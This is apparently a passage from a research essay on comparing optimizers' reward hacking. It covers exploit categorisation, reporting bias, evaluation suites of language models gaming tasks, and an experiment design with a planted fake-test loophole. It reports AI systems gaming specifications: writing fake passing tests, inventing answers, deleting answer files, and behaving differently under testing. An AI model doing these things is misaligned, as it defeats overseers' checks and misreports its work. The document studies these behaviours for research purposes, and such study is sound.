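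The two exploits that Chrabaszcz and colleagues found in Q\*bert, baiting an enemy for extra lives and triggering the scoring bug, look clearly different. All four criteria agree if we apply them in the most natural way. But a coarser version of each criterion makes the two exploits the same:

| Criterion | Natural version: different | Coarser version: the same |
|---|---|---|
| Score or outcome | Only the bug brings nearly a million points | In both, the score rises while the agent stops advancing |
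| Trajectory | One agent keeps jumping off the pyramid, the other hops around on it | In both, the level number stays constant |
| Flaw | One uses a scoring rule, the other a fault in the program | In both, points are a poor measure of progress |
| Fix | Repairing the fault would leave baiting possible | Rewarding completed levels instead of points would stop both |

So for this pair, how finely we describe the exploits matters more than which criterion we choose.

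In other cases, the criteria give conflicting results. In the conciseness experiment, where the reward depended only on an answer's length, a model could answer a question about France's capital with "Milan" or with a nonsense symbol. These answers have different scores and no characters in common, but both exploit the same flaw, and checking answers for correctness would stop both.

Scores can also make one exploit look like two. The exploiting Q\*bert policy triggered the bug in roughly a quarter of its episodes, so its scores fell into two widely separated groups, which a count based on scores would record as two behaviours.

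Trajectories are most useful when researchers know which part to compare. Two agents that take different routes through the first level of Q\*bert will have different full trajectories, even if both then trigger the same bug. Comparing only the steps after the platforms start to blink would group the agents correctly, but researchers can do this only if they have already noticed the blinking.

The flaw is the most informative criterion for deciding whether an exploit comes from the environment, but it is also the hardest to establish. In SocioHack, a plan can score highly because the regulation has a gap or because Gemini-3-flash adds up the points wrongly. The researchers tried to separate these explanations by showing the policy model pairs of plans and asking which would score higher. It was right 53.7% of the time, little better than guessing, and its choice depended heavily on which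 plan came first. The researchers take this as evidence that the plans exploit the rules and not quirks of the scoring model, but the evidence is fairly weak, because RL can reinforce a plan that benefits from a quirk even if the policy model can't predict that quirk.

### From no overlap to complete overlap

Once researchers have sorted exploits into categories, they can measure how much two optimizers have in common. If *A* and *B* are the sets of categories that each found, a common measure is the intersection divided by the union, also known as the Jaccard index:

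$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

It is 0 if the optimizers share nothing and 1 if they found exactly the same categories.

Suppose, to take an invented case, that a cleaning robot earns points from a sensor that counts dirt entering its nozzle and from a camera that rates how clean the floor looks. Robots trained with optimizer A learn to:

- empty the bin and vacuum up the same dirt again
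- park in front of the camera
- sweep dirt under the rug

Robots trained with optimizer B learn to:

- knock over a plant pot and vacuum up the soil
- switch off the lamp
- move one crumb back and forth past the sensor

These are six different behaviours, so the overlap is zero. Grouping them by how they work gives four categories, two of them shared, because emptying the bin and knocking over the pot both create dirt to collect, while blocking the camera and switching off the lamp both stop the camera from seeing the floor. Grouping them by the instrument they fool gives only two categories, both shared.

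| Grouped by | Categories found by A | Categories found by B | Shared | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact behaviour | 3 | 3 | 0 of 6 | 0 |
| How it works | 3 | 3 | 2 of 4 | 0.5 |
| Instrument fooled | 2 | 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 |

The first and last rows describe the same six behaviours, but a researcher could use the first to argue that the exploits come from the optimizers and the last to argue that they come from the environment.

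Coarse categories also create agreement by chance. Imagine an environment with 40 possible exploits, where each optimizer has an independent 10% chance of finding each one. If *g* exploits are merged into each category, an optimizer finds a category with probability *q* = 1 − 0.9ᵍ. Over many such environments, the shared categories make up *q*/(2 − *q*) of all the categories found:

| Exploits per category | Categories | Chance of finding a category | Overlap due to chance |
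|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 10% | 0.05 |
| 5 | 8 | 41% | 0.26 |
| 10 | 4 | 65% | 0.48 |
| 20 | 2 | 88% | 0.78 |

The optimizers here found their exploits independently, so even an overlap of 0.78 does not show a common cause. Overlap can also be low when optimizers are equally prone to the same exploits. In the first row, the two optimizers have the same chance of finding each exploit, yet their overlap is only 0.05.

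A useful baseline is the overlap between two runs of the same optimizer. If two RL runs overlap by 0.3 on average, and an RL run and an ES run also overlap by 0.3, changing the optimizer has made no visible difference. If the RL runs overlap by 0.7 and the RL-ES overlap is still 0.3, the optimizer probably matters. The comparison is valid only if both figures use the same categories and runs of the same length.

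SocioHack's recall figures don't determine how much the methods' matches overlap. Assuming ten amendments per environment, RL matched 196 of the 320 Historical amendments and best-of-*n* matched 172. The two methods could share anywhere from 48 to 172 of these matches, which puts the Jaccard index between 0.15 and 0.88. If they matched amendments independently, the index would be about 0.40. The real figure could be calculated from the judge's existing decisions on each plan and amendment.

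### When one fix closes several exploits

The same-fix criterion is useful to engineers, who want to know how many repairs an environment needs. It also gives a judge something concrete to compare, especially when someone has already written the fix.

Its main weakness is that it depends on how broad the fix is. Turning off the cleaning robot closes all six exploits, and so does replacing both instruments with a human inspector. At the other extreme, a rule against knocking over that particular plant pot closes only one exploit and still lets the robot knock over another pot.

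SocioHack's longer runs produced many narrow patches. Over 100 iterations on the airline environment, the system wrote 54, although the answer key contains only ten amendments. The researchers found that later plans often complied with the wording of the patches but kept the same underlying exploit, because many patches addressed how an exploit had earned points rather than its mechanism. If each successful patch defines a new exploit, the number of exploits partly reflects how badly the patches were written. In a comparison between optimizers, the one whose exploits received narrower patches would seem to have found more exploits.

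The criterion also need not be transitive. To sort exploits into separate categories, we need *x* to be the same as *z* whenever *x* is the same as *y* and *y* is the same as *z*. Suppose the engineers can choose between two repairs to the cleaning robot's task. Deducting points for dirt the robot spills would stop it from emptying its bin or knocking over the pot. Fencing off the furniture would stop it from knocking over the pot or switching off the lamp. The bin exploit then counts as the same as the pot exploit, and the pot exploit as the same as the lamp exploit, but the bin and lamp exploits count as different because neither repair closes both.

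If optimizer A found only the bin exploit and optimizer B found only the lamp exploit, their overlap is 0 when we compare the exploits directly. If we group all exploits linked by shared fixes into one category, the overlap is 1, but only because an exploit that neither optimizer found links the other two.

Researchers can avoid this by fixing a list of repairs and treating two exploits as the same only if exactly the same repairs close them. This rule is transitive. With the two repairs above, the bin, pot and lamp exploits would fall into three categories, because only the first repair closes the bin exploit, each repair closes the pot exploit, and only the second closes the lamp exploit. The drawback is that adding another repair to the list can split a category.

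The right fix can also depend on how the behaviour arose. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* argues that repairing the environment may not be enough when a model cheats on a task for reasons other than a faulty training reward. For example, a model trained on documents about reward hacking may start to cheat even though no reward encouraged it. Suppose best-of-*n* and RL both produce programs that tamper with their tests. The best-of-*n* sample might reflect a tendency the starting model already had, while RL might have taught its model to tamper. The behaviour and the flaw in the tests are the same in both cases, but repairing those tests may not stop the starting model from tampering with others.

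### Fixing the criterion in advance

Researchers should choose their criterion for matching exploits before they see the results. In the cleaning robot example, the same six behaviours give an overlap of 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on the categories used. A researcher who chooses the categories afterwards may bias the result without meaning to, because the same exploit can be described in different ways, and someone who expects two optimizers to behave alike will tend to notice what their exploits share.

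Choosing in advance also lets researchers test the judge. SocioHack instructs its judge to decide whether a plan exploits the "exact same" loophole, but it also defines a match as targeting "fundamentally" the same vulnerability, which suggests a broader standard. Trying the instructions on practice pairs would show whether different judges resolve this ambiguity the same way.

The opposing argument is that the most important exploits may be ones nobody has thought of. Meyerson, Lehman and Miikkulainen, in *Learning Behavior Characterizations for Novelty Search*, observe that researchers usually build behaviour characterizations from hand-designed features, which limits the characterizations to what people can think of. A researcher who recorded only where a Q\*bert agent moved would miss that the level failed to advance.

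SocioHack's answer key has the same limitation. After the researchers removed near-duplicates, 12.8% of RL's Historical plans and 34.2% of its Synthetic plans matched no known amendment. Some of these plans may use real loopholes that no regulator has closed. In one environment, the later patches corresponded to reforms that legislators had proposed but not enacted. Other unmatched plans may not work.

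In the paper, a plan that matches no known amendment lowers a method's precision, the share of its plans that do match one, but raises its novelty score. RL has the highest scores for both on Historical, with 90.85% precision and 12.8% novelty. The two percentages add up to more than 100% because the researchers removed near-duplicates only for novelty. For that step they used a different criterion of sameness, discarding a plan if its text was too similar to an earlier plan's.

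Researchers could decide in advance to classify exploits by the flaw they use and write down how specific the description of a flaw must be, then add a category whenever an exploit fits none of the existing ones. The people who add categories should not know which optimizer produced the exploit, because their expectations could affect the measured overlap between optimizers' exploits.

Researchers could also report the overlap under several criteria. Results in evolutionary search depend on the chosen measure of similarity, and *Behavioral Diversity with Multiple Behavioral Distances* similarly suggests that using all plausible measures could work better than picking one. If two optimizers overlap more than chance would predict under every reasonable criterion, the choice of criterion is no longer a serious objection. If the overlap is 0 under one criterion and 1 under another, as with the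 cleaning robot, readers need to see both figures.

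## Collections of anecdotes: why absent exploits go unreported

To measure how much two optimizers' exploits overlap, a researcher needs to know which exploits each optimizer failed to find as well as which it found. Most public evidence on specification gaming covers only the exploits that were found. People who argue that exploits recur regardless of the optimizer usually cite two collections. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* contains 32 anecdotes from evolutionary computing, and Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, maintains a spreadsheet of examples from many kinds of systems.

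The collections leave little doubt that many kinds of optimizer game their objectives, but they cannot show how often, because they don't count the runs, environments and optimizers that produced no exploits.

### How the entries were gathered

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* collected anecdotes through mailing lists for researchers who study evolution in computers. It includes 32 of the 90 submissions. These 32 represent the work of more than 50 people, and everyone who submitted one became a co-author. The stories are first-hand and the paper describes them as fact-checked, so they are more reliable than the versions researchers had been passing on by word of mouth.

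Only two of the collection's four categories concern gaming. One covers badly chosen scores, and the other covers software or hardware bugs that evolution exploited. The remaining stories describe legitimate solutions that exceeded expectations, or resemblances to biology.

The organizers conclude that surprise in digital evolution is common. They acknowledge that they offer no formal proof and suggest a survey to measure how often researchers are surprised. Without that survey, we can't calculate a rate from the submissions, because ninety surprises would be 10% of 900 projects but 0.1% of 90,000.

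Krakovna built her list by merging several earlier ones and inviting submissions through an online form. She includes an example only if it fits the definition of specification gaming and is not merely surprising. The list had 30 entries in April 2018 and, two years later, around 60. At that point, Krakovna and colleagues called specification gaming common and cited the list to show how many ways an agent can game an objective.

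A copy of the spreadsheet *Specification Gaming Examples* has 62 entries. Its columns cover what happened, who did the experiment, where they described it and who passed it on, but not the optimizer, the number of training runs or the number of runs without the exploit. The list's growth also partly reflects publicity, since a commenter on *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a post about the list, wrote that recent attention had brought in a number of new submissions.

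The two collections also overlap. Fourteen of the 62 entries cite *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, and three more, including both Q\*bert exploits, describe cases that also appear there. About 25 entries involve evolution, so more than half of those came from a single call for anecdotes. Comparing the number of evolutionary and RL entries would therefore partly measure whom the collectors asked.

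### What one documented case proves

A single well-documented case is enough to prove that an exploit is possible. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes one involving GenProg, a program that evolves repairs for faulty software. In one experiment, GenProg scored each candidate repair by comparing the repaired program's output with a correct answer stored in a text file. One candidate deleted the answer files, and it and all its peers then received perfect scores.

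In one GenProg run, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores after one of them deleted files that the tests relied on. This proves that the exploit was reachable through GenProg's interface, even if a thousand other runs never deleted a file. The story also gives other researchers a specific flaw to look for in their own tests, but it doesn't help them estimate how often they will find it. Even the number of perfect scores within that run would mislead, because only one candidate had deleted the files.

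One anecdote in the collection comes close to comparing optimizers. An earlier paper had used a different kind of optimizer to identify certain lens system designs as probably optimal. Researchers then used evolution to design a system that scored twice as well, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick, which the formal specification did not forbid.

This looks like an "only A" result, in which evolution exploited a gap in the specification and the other optimizer did not. The anecdote shows that the specification needed a limit on thickness. But it omits how many times each optimizer ran, how large the budgets were and whether the earlier search allowed such a thick lens. Without those details, we can't tell whether the other optimizer was less prone to the exploit or never had a chance to find it.

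Some of the collection's other stories include how often the result occurred. In an experiment with digital organisms, evolution produced a complex logical function in about half of the replicate populations, so readers know that the function is neither a fluke nor inevitable. None of the gaming anecdotes gives the number of runs with and without the exploit.

### Similar exploits in different environments

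Neither collection contains a case in which two optimizers exploit the same loophole in the same environment. Their evidence that exploits recur comes from similar exploits in different environments.

One of the best pairs of examples involves falling over. In 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures and scored them by their average speed over the ground. They became tall and rigid and fell over instead of learning to walk. The list also includes a 2018 RL agent that could modify its own body and grew extremely long legs, which let it reach its goal by falling forward.

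This pair suggests that rewarding movement encourages falling when the search can also change the body. But we find such pairs by looking for similarities in a list of exploits. To know whether falling is the usual outcome, we would also need the experiments in which creatures with adjustable bodies learned to walk instead.

Short descriptions can also make it hard to judge whether an exploit has recurred. According to one entry in *Specification Gaming Examples*, an agent playing Montezuma's Revenge in 2018 learned to make a key reappear. This might be the same loop that researchers using tree search later described as undocumented, or another way of getting a second key. The entry is too brief to tell which, and it adds that the key's return may be an intended feature of the game.

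### How an absence gets lost

Researchers who encounter an exploit have something more interesting to report than an ordinary experiment. The call for anecdotes added to this imbalance, because researchers could earn co-authorship with a good surprise but not with an uneventful project.

Null results appear in the collection only when something surprising followed. Carole Knibbe and Guillaume Beslon built a model, Aevol, to study how the order of genes evolves. None of their promising early results held up statistically, and the project seemed likely to fail. Then Knibbe mentioned to a colleague in a corridor that genome size seemed to vary with the mutation rate, which she considered trivial. He told her that part of the finding was new, and the finding led to a new line of research. Without that conversation, most readers would probably never have heard of the failed work on gene order.

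Exploits also go unreported because researchers patch them before the final experiment begins, as Lehman describes. Charles Ofria patched his system several times while trying to stop digital organisms from evolving to replicate faster. He tested each mutant in isolation and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. But the organisms evolved to recognize the test's inputs and stop replicating during the test.

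Ofria then made the test inputs match those of the normal environment. The organisms began performing the tasks that sped up their replication only some of the time, so some of them passed the test and replicated faster afterwards. He solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage. Repairs make real exploits seem absent, because a paper that described only this last version would appear to report an experiment without one.

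Sometimes an exploit ends a project. William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The evolutionary search placed all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists corrected their model, the search found a solution that broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

Researchers can also mistake an exploit for success if they don't check what produced a high score. Peter Krcah evolved creatures to jump and scored them by how high their initially lowest block rose. Some scores improved nearly tenfold. He had to watch the creatures to discover that they had grown long poles and were somersaulting without jumping.

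Researchers tend to look closely when a result seems too good. Robert Feldt became suspicious when evolution almost immediately found near-perfect ways to brake a landing aircraft, and he traced the scores to an overflow error in the simulator. Babak Hodjat's team also suspected a program that seemed too short to work, but it was valid and passed every possible test. An exploit that scored only slightly better than a legitimate solution would be much less likely to prompt such a check.

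To report that an exploit is absent, researchers have to do more than fail to notice one. They have to decide what would count as an exploit, then search the final policies for it. If they searched only for the Q\*bert scoring bug, they could claim at most that they had not found that bug.

Even when a careful search finds no exploit, a reviewer can always object that a longer run, a larger network or better tuning might have found one. More runs can't fully answer this objection, which doesn't apply to a recording of an exploit that works. Researchers can bound the exploit rate for a particular optimizer and budget, as with the zero counts for Q\*bert, but they can't show that the environment is safe from every optimizer.

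Publishing conventions discourage both kinds of report. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* gives three reasons why exploits are rarely published. Researchers consider surprise too subjective for a scientific paper, the exploit usually has little to do with their question, and papers conventionally present only the final, successful experiments. The organizers add that reviewers often punish departures from this convention. Lehman likewise thinks that experiments in which an easily measured proxy fails are unlikely to be pursued or published. These claims rest on the judgement of experienced practitioners rather than on measured publication rates.

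### How one project in ten becomes three reports in four

Collections of anecdotes can make exploits look much more common than they are if researchers report exploits more often than their absence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that exploits occur in 10% of projects, and that researchers report half of the exploits but only 2% of the absences. Out of 1,000 projects, 100 have an exploit, and researchers report 50 of them. The other 900 have none, and researchers report 18 of those. Exploits make up 50 of the 68 reports, or about 74%.

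In general, if a share *p* of projects meet an exploit, researchers report exploits at rate *r*₁ and they report absences at rate *r*₀, then the share of reports that describe an exploit is

$$\frac{p\,r_1}{p\,r_1 + (1-p)\,r_0}$$

The effect is easier to see in odds. The true odds of an exploit are 1 to 9. Because researchers are 25 times as likely to report an exploit as an absence, the odds among reports are 25 to 9. A collection of anecdotes is the extreme case, with *r*₀ equal to zero, so every report describes an exploit whatever the true rate:

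| Projects that meet an exploit | Exploits among reports, if 2% of absences appear | Exploits among reports, if no absences appear |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 100% |
| 10% | 74% | 100% |
| 50% | 96% | 100% |

The literature can also under-report exploits and still make them look too common. If researchers reported only 10 of the 100 exploits, the 1,000 projects would yield 10 reports of exploits and 18 of absences. Exploits would then make up 36% of the reports, more than three times the true rate of 10%. So even if Lehman is right that reward hacking is under-reported, readers can still overestimate the share of projects it affects.

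A reader who knew both reporting rates could calculate the true share, but neither collection provides them. The organizers' proposed survey would help if it asked researchers about their most recent project, since asking about the most memorable one would bring back the same bias. It would also need responses from researchers without a good story, who might ignore it.

### Second sightings of a known exploit

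The same filter can make exploits seem to recur across optimizers more often than they do. Suppose optimizer A has exploited a bug in some environment and the discovery is well known. A hundred other teams then run optimizer B in that environment. Ten find the known bug, ten find a new exploit and eighty find no exploit.

The teams that find the known bug can recognize it and cite the earlier discovery, and reviewers will readily believe them. Suppose half of these teams publish. New exploits are harder to notice and explain, so suppose only 10% of them appear in print, along with 2% of the cases where no exploit was found.

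| What B finds | Projects | Chance of a report | Expected reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The known exploit | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| A new exploit | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| Nothing | 80 | 2% | 1.6 |

Five of the six reported exploits are repeats, although only half of the exploits B found were repeats. Readers would see that two optimizers found the same bug and blame the environment, without learning that B missed that bug in 90 of 100 projects.

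Collections can also understate how often different optimizers find the same exploit. If journals prefer novel results, a second sighting may be harder to publish than the first. A list with one entry per exploit would probably omit a second team's report of the Q\*bert bug. If the RL agent QR-DQN owed its high Q\*bert score to the same bug, one such repeat has already gone unreported. We therefore can't tell from the collections whether they overstate or understate recurrence between optimizers.

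### Evaluation suites that publish every rate

An evaluation suite avoids much of this selection by fixing the tests in advance and reporting the results for every system. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a language model can score well by doing something its developers or users do not want.

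In one setting, the model must complete several data-entry tasks, but the file describing one of them is empty. The model games the test if it doesn't report the missing description and instead invents an answer that passes a loose check. In another, a sales agent can reach its quota only by logging an invalid sale. Two coding settings include a test that expects the wrong output, so a program that passes every test must give at least one incorrect answer.

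Each setting defines the exploit, so an attempt without it counts as much as an attempt with it. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that every leading model they tested gamed the specification at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 had the highest overall rate, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest. Newer models have since replaced all three, but the format of the results matters more here than the ranking.

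That format can show when gaming is nearly absent. When the prompt told models to skip any data-entry task they could not solve, the gaming rate in that setting fell to 7% for Grok and below 3% for every other model. The format can also show mixed results. More reasoning effort raised the average rate for every model that had the option, but the rate fell in at least one setting for each of them. Someone collecting anecdotes could have found examples of either trend.

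The suite also provides some evidence about RL. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open-weight models. In each pair, developers had trained the second model from the first with RL on reasoning tasks. The second model gamed more often in all four pairs, by 32% to 170% in relative terms. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. The researchers suggest that the coding increase may be larger because developers used many coding tasks in the RL training.

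These rates cannot replace run-level exploit rates, because each pair contains only one RL training run. The confidence intervals describe how much a rate would vary if the same models made more attempts. In the sales setting, for example, each result comes from 100 attempts at one prompt. If RL were equally likely to raise or lower a model's rate, all four pairs would still move in the same direction one time in eight. The pairs come from different developers with different training data, which makes the agreement more impressive but makes it harder to tell which part of the training was responsible.

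No one trained the same four starting models on the same tasks with an evolution strategy, so we can't tell whether the increase comes from RL in particular or from any training that rewards correct answers. In one pair, the developers also used DPO, which trains directly on preferences, between the two versions.

Some of the low gaming rates before RL may reflect a lack of ability. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues observed that the earlier models had more trouble making progress in complicated settings such as data entry, which made gaming impossible. A model that can't finish the task and a model that finishes it honestly both count as not gaming. Reporting failures separately from honest completions would show how much of the increase in gaming comes from fewer failures and how much from fewer honest completions.

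The suite's method of calculating two of its rates also makes a true zero hard to record. In the customer-service setting, the model should give every customer a link for rating its performance. Its gaming rate is the share of angry customers who don't get the link minus the share of friendly customers who don't, with negative results counted as zero. Suppose a model forgets the link 20% of the time with angry and friendly customers alike, and has 100 conversations with each group. Positive chance differences would count as gaming, but negative ones would count as zero, so its measured rate would average about 2% even though it never games. Reporting negative differences as they are would remove this bias. The email-assistant setting uses the same kind of calculation.

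Finally, a suite measures how often models use loopholes that its designers put there. It doesn't measure how many ordinary projects contain a loophole, so it can't supply the 10% in the earlier calculation. It will also miss most exploits that nobody thought to test for. Before GenProg deleted its own answer key, few people would have designed a test for that. Anecdotes are a good source of exploits for a suite, which can then measure how often different systems use them.

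## Designing a comparison that can tell optimizer from environment

An evaluation suite counts every attempt to exploit a loophole, but it tests models that are already trained. To compare optimizers, researchers have to train the models themselves and keep everything except the optimizer the same. For example, they could train one copy of a small language model with GRPO and another with an evolution strategy, then compare how often each copy exploits a loophole in programming tests.

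Even comparisons of ordinary performance are hard to make fair. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) repeated a well-known comparison of two RL algorithms, SAC and DDPG, on the simulated runner HalfCheetah in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*. SAC scored lower than published until they added an opening phase of 10,000 random actions, which was in the original code but not in the paper. With better settings, DDPG was competitive with SAC and probably better when neither had the random phase. Patterson and colleagues came closest to the published curves by keeping only the best five of 30 seeds, which they call bad practice. Their results show how much such choices can change a result, but not that the original team selected seeds this way.

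### One environment with a loophole and one without

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) introduces an environment that suits this experiment. The model receives a LeetCode programming problem and a note that a function called `run_tests()` will check its answer. It never sees that function, but it can write its own version, which the scorer will run. An answer earns 0.5 points if it compiles and 3 more if it passes either the hidden tests or the model's own.

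In the second environment, the scorer ignores any tests the model writes. The problems, the prompt and the rest of the reward stay the same. This version shows whether each optimizer can train a model to program at all, and how often its models write fake tests when doing so doesn't raise their reward. Wu and Tang (2026, *From Rebound to Remedy*) made a similar comparison by training two models with and without permission to rewrite the tests, though only with GRPO.

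Both optimizers need the same prompt and the same limit on answer length, since a change to the environment as small as a two-cell move can remove the boat race exploit. Researchers should choose the reward before running either optimizer, because PyBullet's walking rewards were designed around RL. Both optimizers should also see the problems in the same order. Deng and colleagues used a simulator to choose four orderings likely to delay hacking, and in real GRPO runs hacking became dominant 97% later on average than with four ordinary orderings.

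The problems should be hard for the starting model, because a model that never games easy problems may still game hard ones. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026), a language model learned to fool an automated judge of mathematics answers in 12 of 21 GRPO runs on hard problems and in none of 12 on easy ones. When Wu and Tang switched to easier programming problems, one of their two models stopped hacking. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never used the available exploits on the standard tasks, but did so 1.8% and 1.2% of the time when the honest solution became harder.

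### Budgets and tuning

In Deng and colleagues' usual set-up, GRPO generates 256 answers per step, 16 to each of 16 problems. ES can match this with 32 noisy copies of the model answering eight problems each. But ES will probably use less computing time per answer, and the ranking of PPO and best-of-*n* showed how much the choice of unit can matter. Each run should therefore continue until it has used up both an answer budget of about 61,000 and a computing budget of about 13 GPU-hours. Those are roughly the averages for a GRPO run on the smallest model they trained, which has 0.6 billion parameters.

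The researchers evaluate a checkpoint every ten steps and plot the share of runs that exploit the loophole against both budgets, because a single stopping point could badly mislead them. Wu and Tang's models tried to rewrite the tests from the first step, but their own solutions failed the tests they wrote. Between about steps 10 and 25, the models mostly attempted honest solutions, so someone who stopped at step 20 would have reported that hacking was fading. After about step 25, the models learned to replace the tests with print statements that always pass. The same pattern appeared with all five seeds for both models.

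For tuning, each optimizer gets eight configurations with three seeds each. Patterson and colleagues regard an equal number of configurations as the minimum for fairness, and the conciseness experiment on ES and GRPO did not meet it. All tuning should take place in the environment without the loophole, so that it cannot select for or against the exploit. The configuration chosen for each optimizer is the one that solves the most problems on the hidden tests.

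The researchers then fix the two winning configurations and train each on new seeds. Patterson and colleagues recommend this two-stage method as a reasonable start, but warn that it ignores the chance of having picked the wrong configuration, which is considerable with three seeds. If the runner-up is close, it is worth running too. The comparison includes every second-stage run, even any that diverge.

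This tuning rule suits a comparison of the optimizers themselves. A company that tunes on the flawed reward may care more about what its whole procedure produces. In that case, tuning counts as part of the optimizer, and both methods should be tuned on that reward.

### Deciding in advance what counts

An answer uses the exploit if it includes its own `run_tests()`, passes those tests and fails the hidden ones. Deng and colleagues also count a correct program as a hack if its tests are strictly weaker than the hidden suite, so a model that solves the problem and adds three genuine tests could be counted as hacking.

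The researchers also need a rule for classifying whole runs, because one stray exploit should not make a run count as exploiting. Deng and colleagues say hacking has taken over when at least half of the sampled answers in a step are hacks. Lyu and colleagues look for a hacking rate at least five percentage points higher than at the start of training, in two evaluations in a row. A policy that went from never hacking to hacking in 20% of its answers would count under the second rule but not the first. In this experiment, a run counts as exploiting if at least half of the final policy's answers to 200 new problems use the exploit. Both optimizers' policies produce these answers by sampling, however they produced answers during training.

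A narrow definition will miss exploits that nobody expected, so someone should also read 20 answers from every final policy without knowing which optimizer trained it. If a policy uses an unexpected exploit in 10% of its answers, a sample of 20 has an 88% chance of containing it. Whoever reads the answers needs written rules for grouping the exploits they find, because in the invented cleaning-robot example the two optimizers' exploits overlapped completely or not at all, depending on the grouping.

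Finally, the researchers write down their predictions before the runs, so that correct ones can't be dismissed as explanations invented afterwards. Lyu and colleagues recorded which exploit they expected the optimizer to find first in each of ten later runs, and were right in nine.

Saving the hidden-test result for every answer during training also helps. Oved and colleagues note that storing one extra number per program would have made their reruns unnecessary.

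### Positive controls

If no ES run exploits the loophole, ES may be unlikely to find it, ES may be unable to retain it once found, or the chosen settings may allow too little exploration to find any exploit. Positive controls, which are runs where the exploit should appear, help distinguish these explanations.

One control tests whether an optimizer keeps the exploit once the model has learned it. The researchers fine-tune the starting model until about half of its answers contain fake tests that pass, then continue training with each optimizer. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports a similar control on a different task, but only with GRPO. The starting model already hacked in 56% of its test answers, and GRPO raised this to 98%, with increases in all five seeds. If ES lost the exploit in this control, its rate of zero in the main experiment would not show that ES had failed to find the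 exploit.

A second control tests whether the optimizer can find an easy exploit. For example, the scorer could give full marks to any answer containing a specific comment that the starting model writes about 1% of the time. Lyu and colleagues built a judge that accepted any answer whose result was not boxed, and the policy began to exploit it at step 150, after about 300 accepted answers. An optimizer that misses this kind of exploit is probably exploring or learning too little for its zero exploit rates on other tests to be informative.

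Lyu and colleagues also offer a way to tell how easy an exploit is before training. They multiply the number of answers per step by the share that use the exploit and by the chance that the judge accepts it:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat{p} \times P(\text{accepted})$$

Exposure is the expected number of rewarded exploits per step at the start of training. In the 12 main runs where the model came to exploit the judge, the first exploit to take hold was always the one with the highest exposure. No exploit with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in any main run.

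The formula was tested only with GRPO, but researchers could measure a similar quantity for ES by adding its noise to the starting model and counting the answers from these noisy copies that use the exploit. If GRPO starts with an exposure of 2 and ES with 0.01, they differ in what they sample before either updates the model.

### The price of planting a loophole

Planted loopholes can be much easier to find than natural ones. Lyu and colleagues had to plant theirs in the policy, by adding exploiting answers to its fine-tuning data, because their original model produced only 19 such answers out of 174,760. Even if the judge had accepted all 19, the exploit's exposure would have been about 70 times too low to match that of any exploit that took hold first. Control runs without planted answers showed no exploitation.

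Researchers may also select loopholes that suit one optimizer. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes six toy environments that its researchers tuned until ordinary RL reliably learned the hack. This tuning is sensible for testing ways to remove hacks, but a comparison with ES in those environments would be biased because nobody checked whether ES could find the same hacks.

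Natural exploits are often too rare to study. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that research agents seldom hacked when their instructions forbade it, and then in only a few ways, so its benchmark combines 41 natural cases with 128 artificial ones. Planted exploits are also easier to detect. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), software flags an agent whenever it uses planted material such as a hidden solution file, so detection doesn't depend on a fallible judge.

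The `run_tests()` loophole is also deliberate, so the experiment cannot show how often either optimizer finds subtler flaws. The researchers could learn more by planting the exploit at several strengths, as Lyu and colleagues did when they put each exploit in 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the fine-tuning examples. If ES falls further behind GRPO as the exploit gets rarer, the planted version probably understates the difference for natural exploits. The researchers should run both optimizers from each of several fine-tuned starting models, because runs that share a starting model also share its quirks.

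### How many runs

Three runs per algorithm were far too few for the Q\*bert bug. The number needed depends on the true run-level exploit rates, *p*_A and *p*_B. For an 80% chance of a significant difference at the 5% level, the usual approximation for the number of runs per optimizer is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.84\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B)}\right)^2}{(p_A - p_B)^2}$$

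where p̄ is the average of the two rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and 0.84 to the 80% chance, which statisticians call power. Fisher's exact test is more cautious and needs somewhat more runs:

| True rates | Runs per optimizer, approximation | Runs per optimizer, Fisher's test |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 60% | 23 | about 28 |
| 5% and 15% | 141 | about 160 |

In both rows, one rate is three times the other, but the gap is 40 percentage points in the first and 10 in the second. Comparisons involving rare exploits therefore need more runs, because smaller gaps are harder to detect.

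The results below are invented to illustrate a comparison with 30 runs for each optimizer in each environment and ten for each positive control. A run "learns honestly" if it does not count as exploiting and its solve rate is at least five percentage points higher than the starting model's.

| Condition | Optimizer | Exploits | Learns honestly | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loophole present | GRPO | 18 | 9 | 3 |
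| Loophole present | ES | 6 | 17 | 7 |
| Loophole absent | GRPO | 0 | 26 | 4 |
| Loophole absent | ES | 0 | 22 | 8 |
| Starts with the exploit | GRPO | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Starts with the exploit | ES | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Easy exploit | GRPO | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Easy exploit | ES | 8 | 1 | 1 |

GRPO exploits the loophole in 60% of its runs and ES in 20%. Fisher's test gives *p* = 0.003, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 17 to 63 percentage points. ES learns well enough without the loophole, usually keeps the exploit if it starts with it, and can find an easy exploit. The most likely explanation is that ES finds this exploit less often within this budget.

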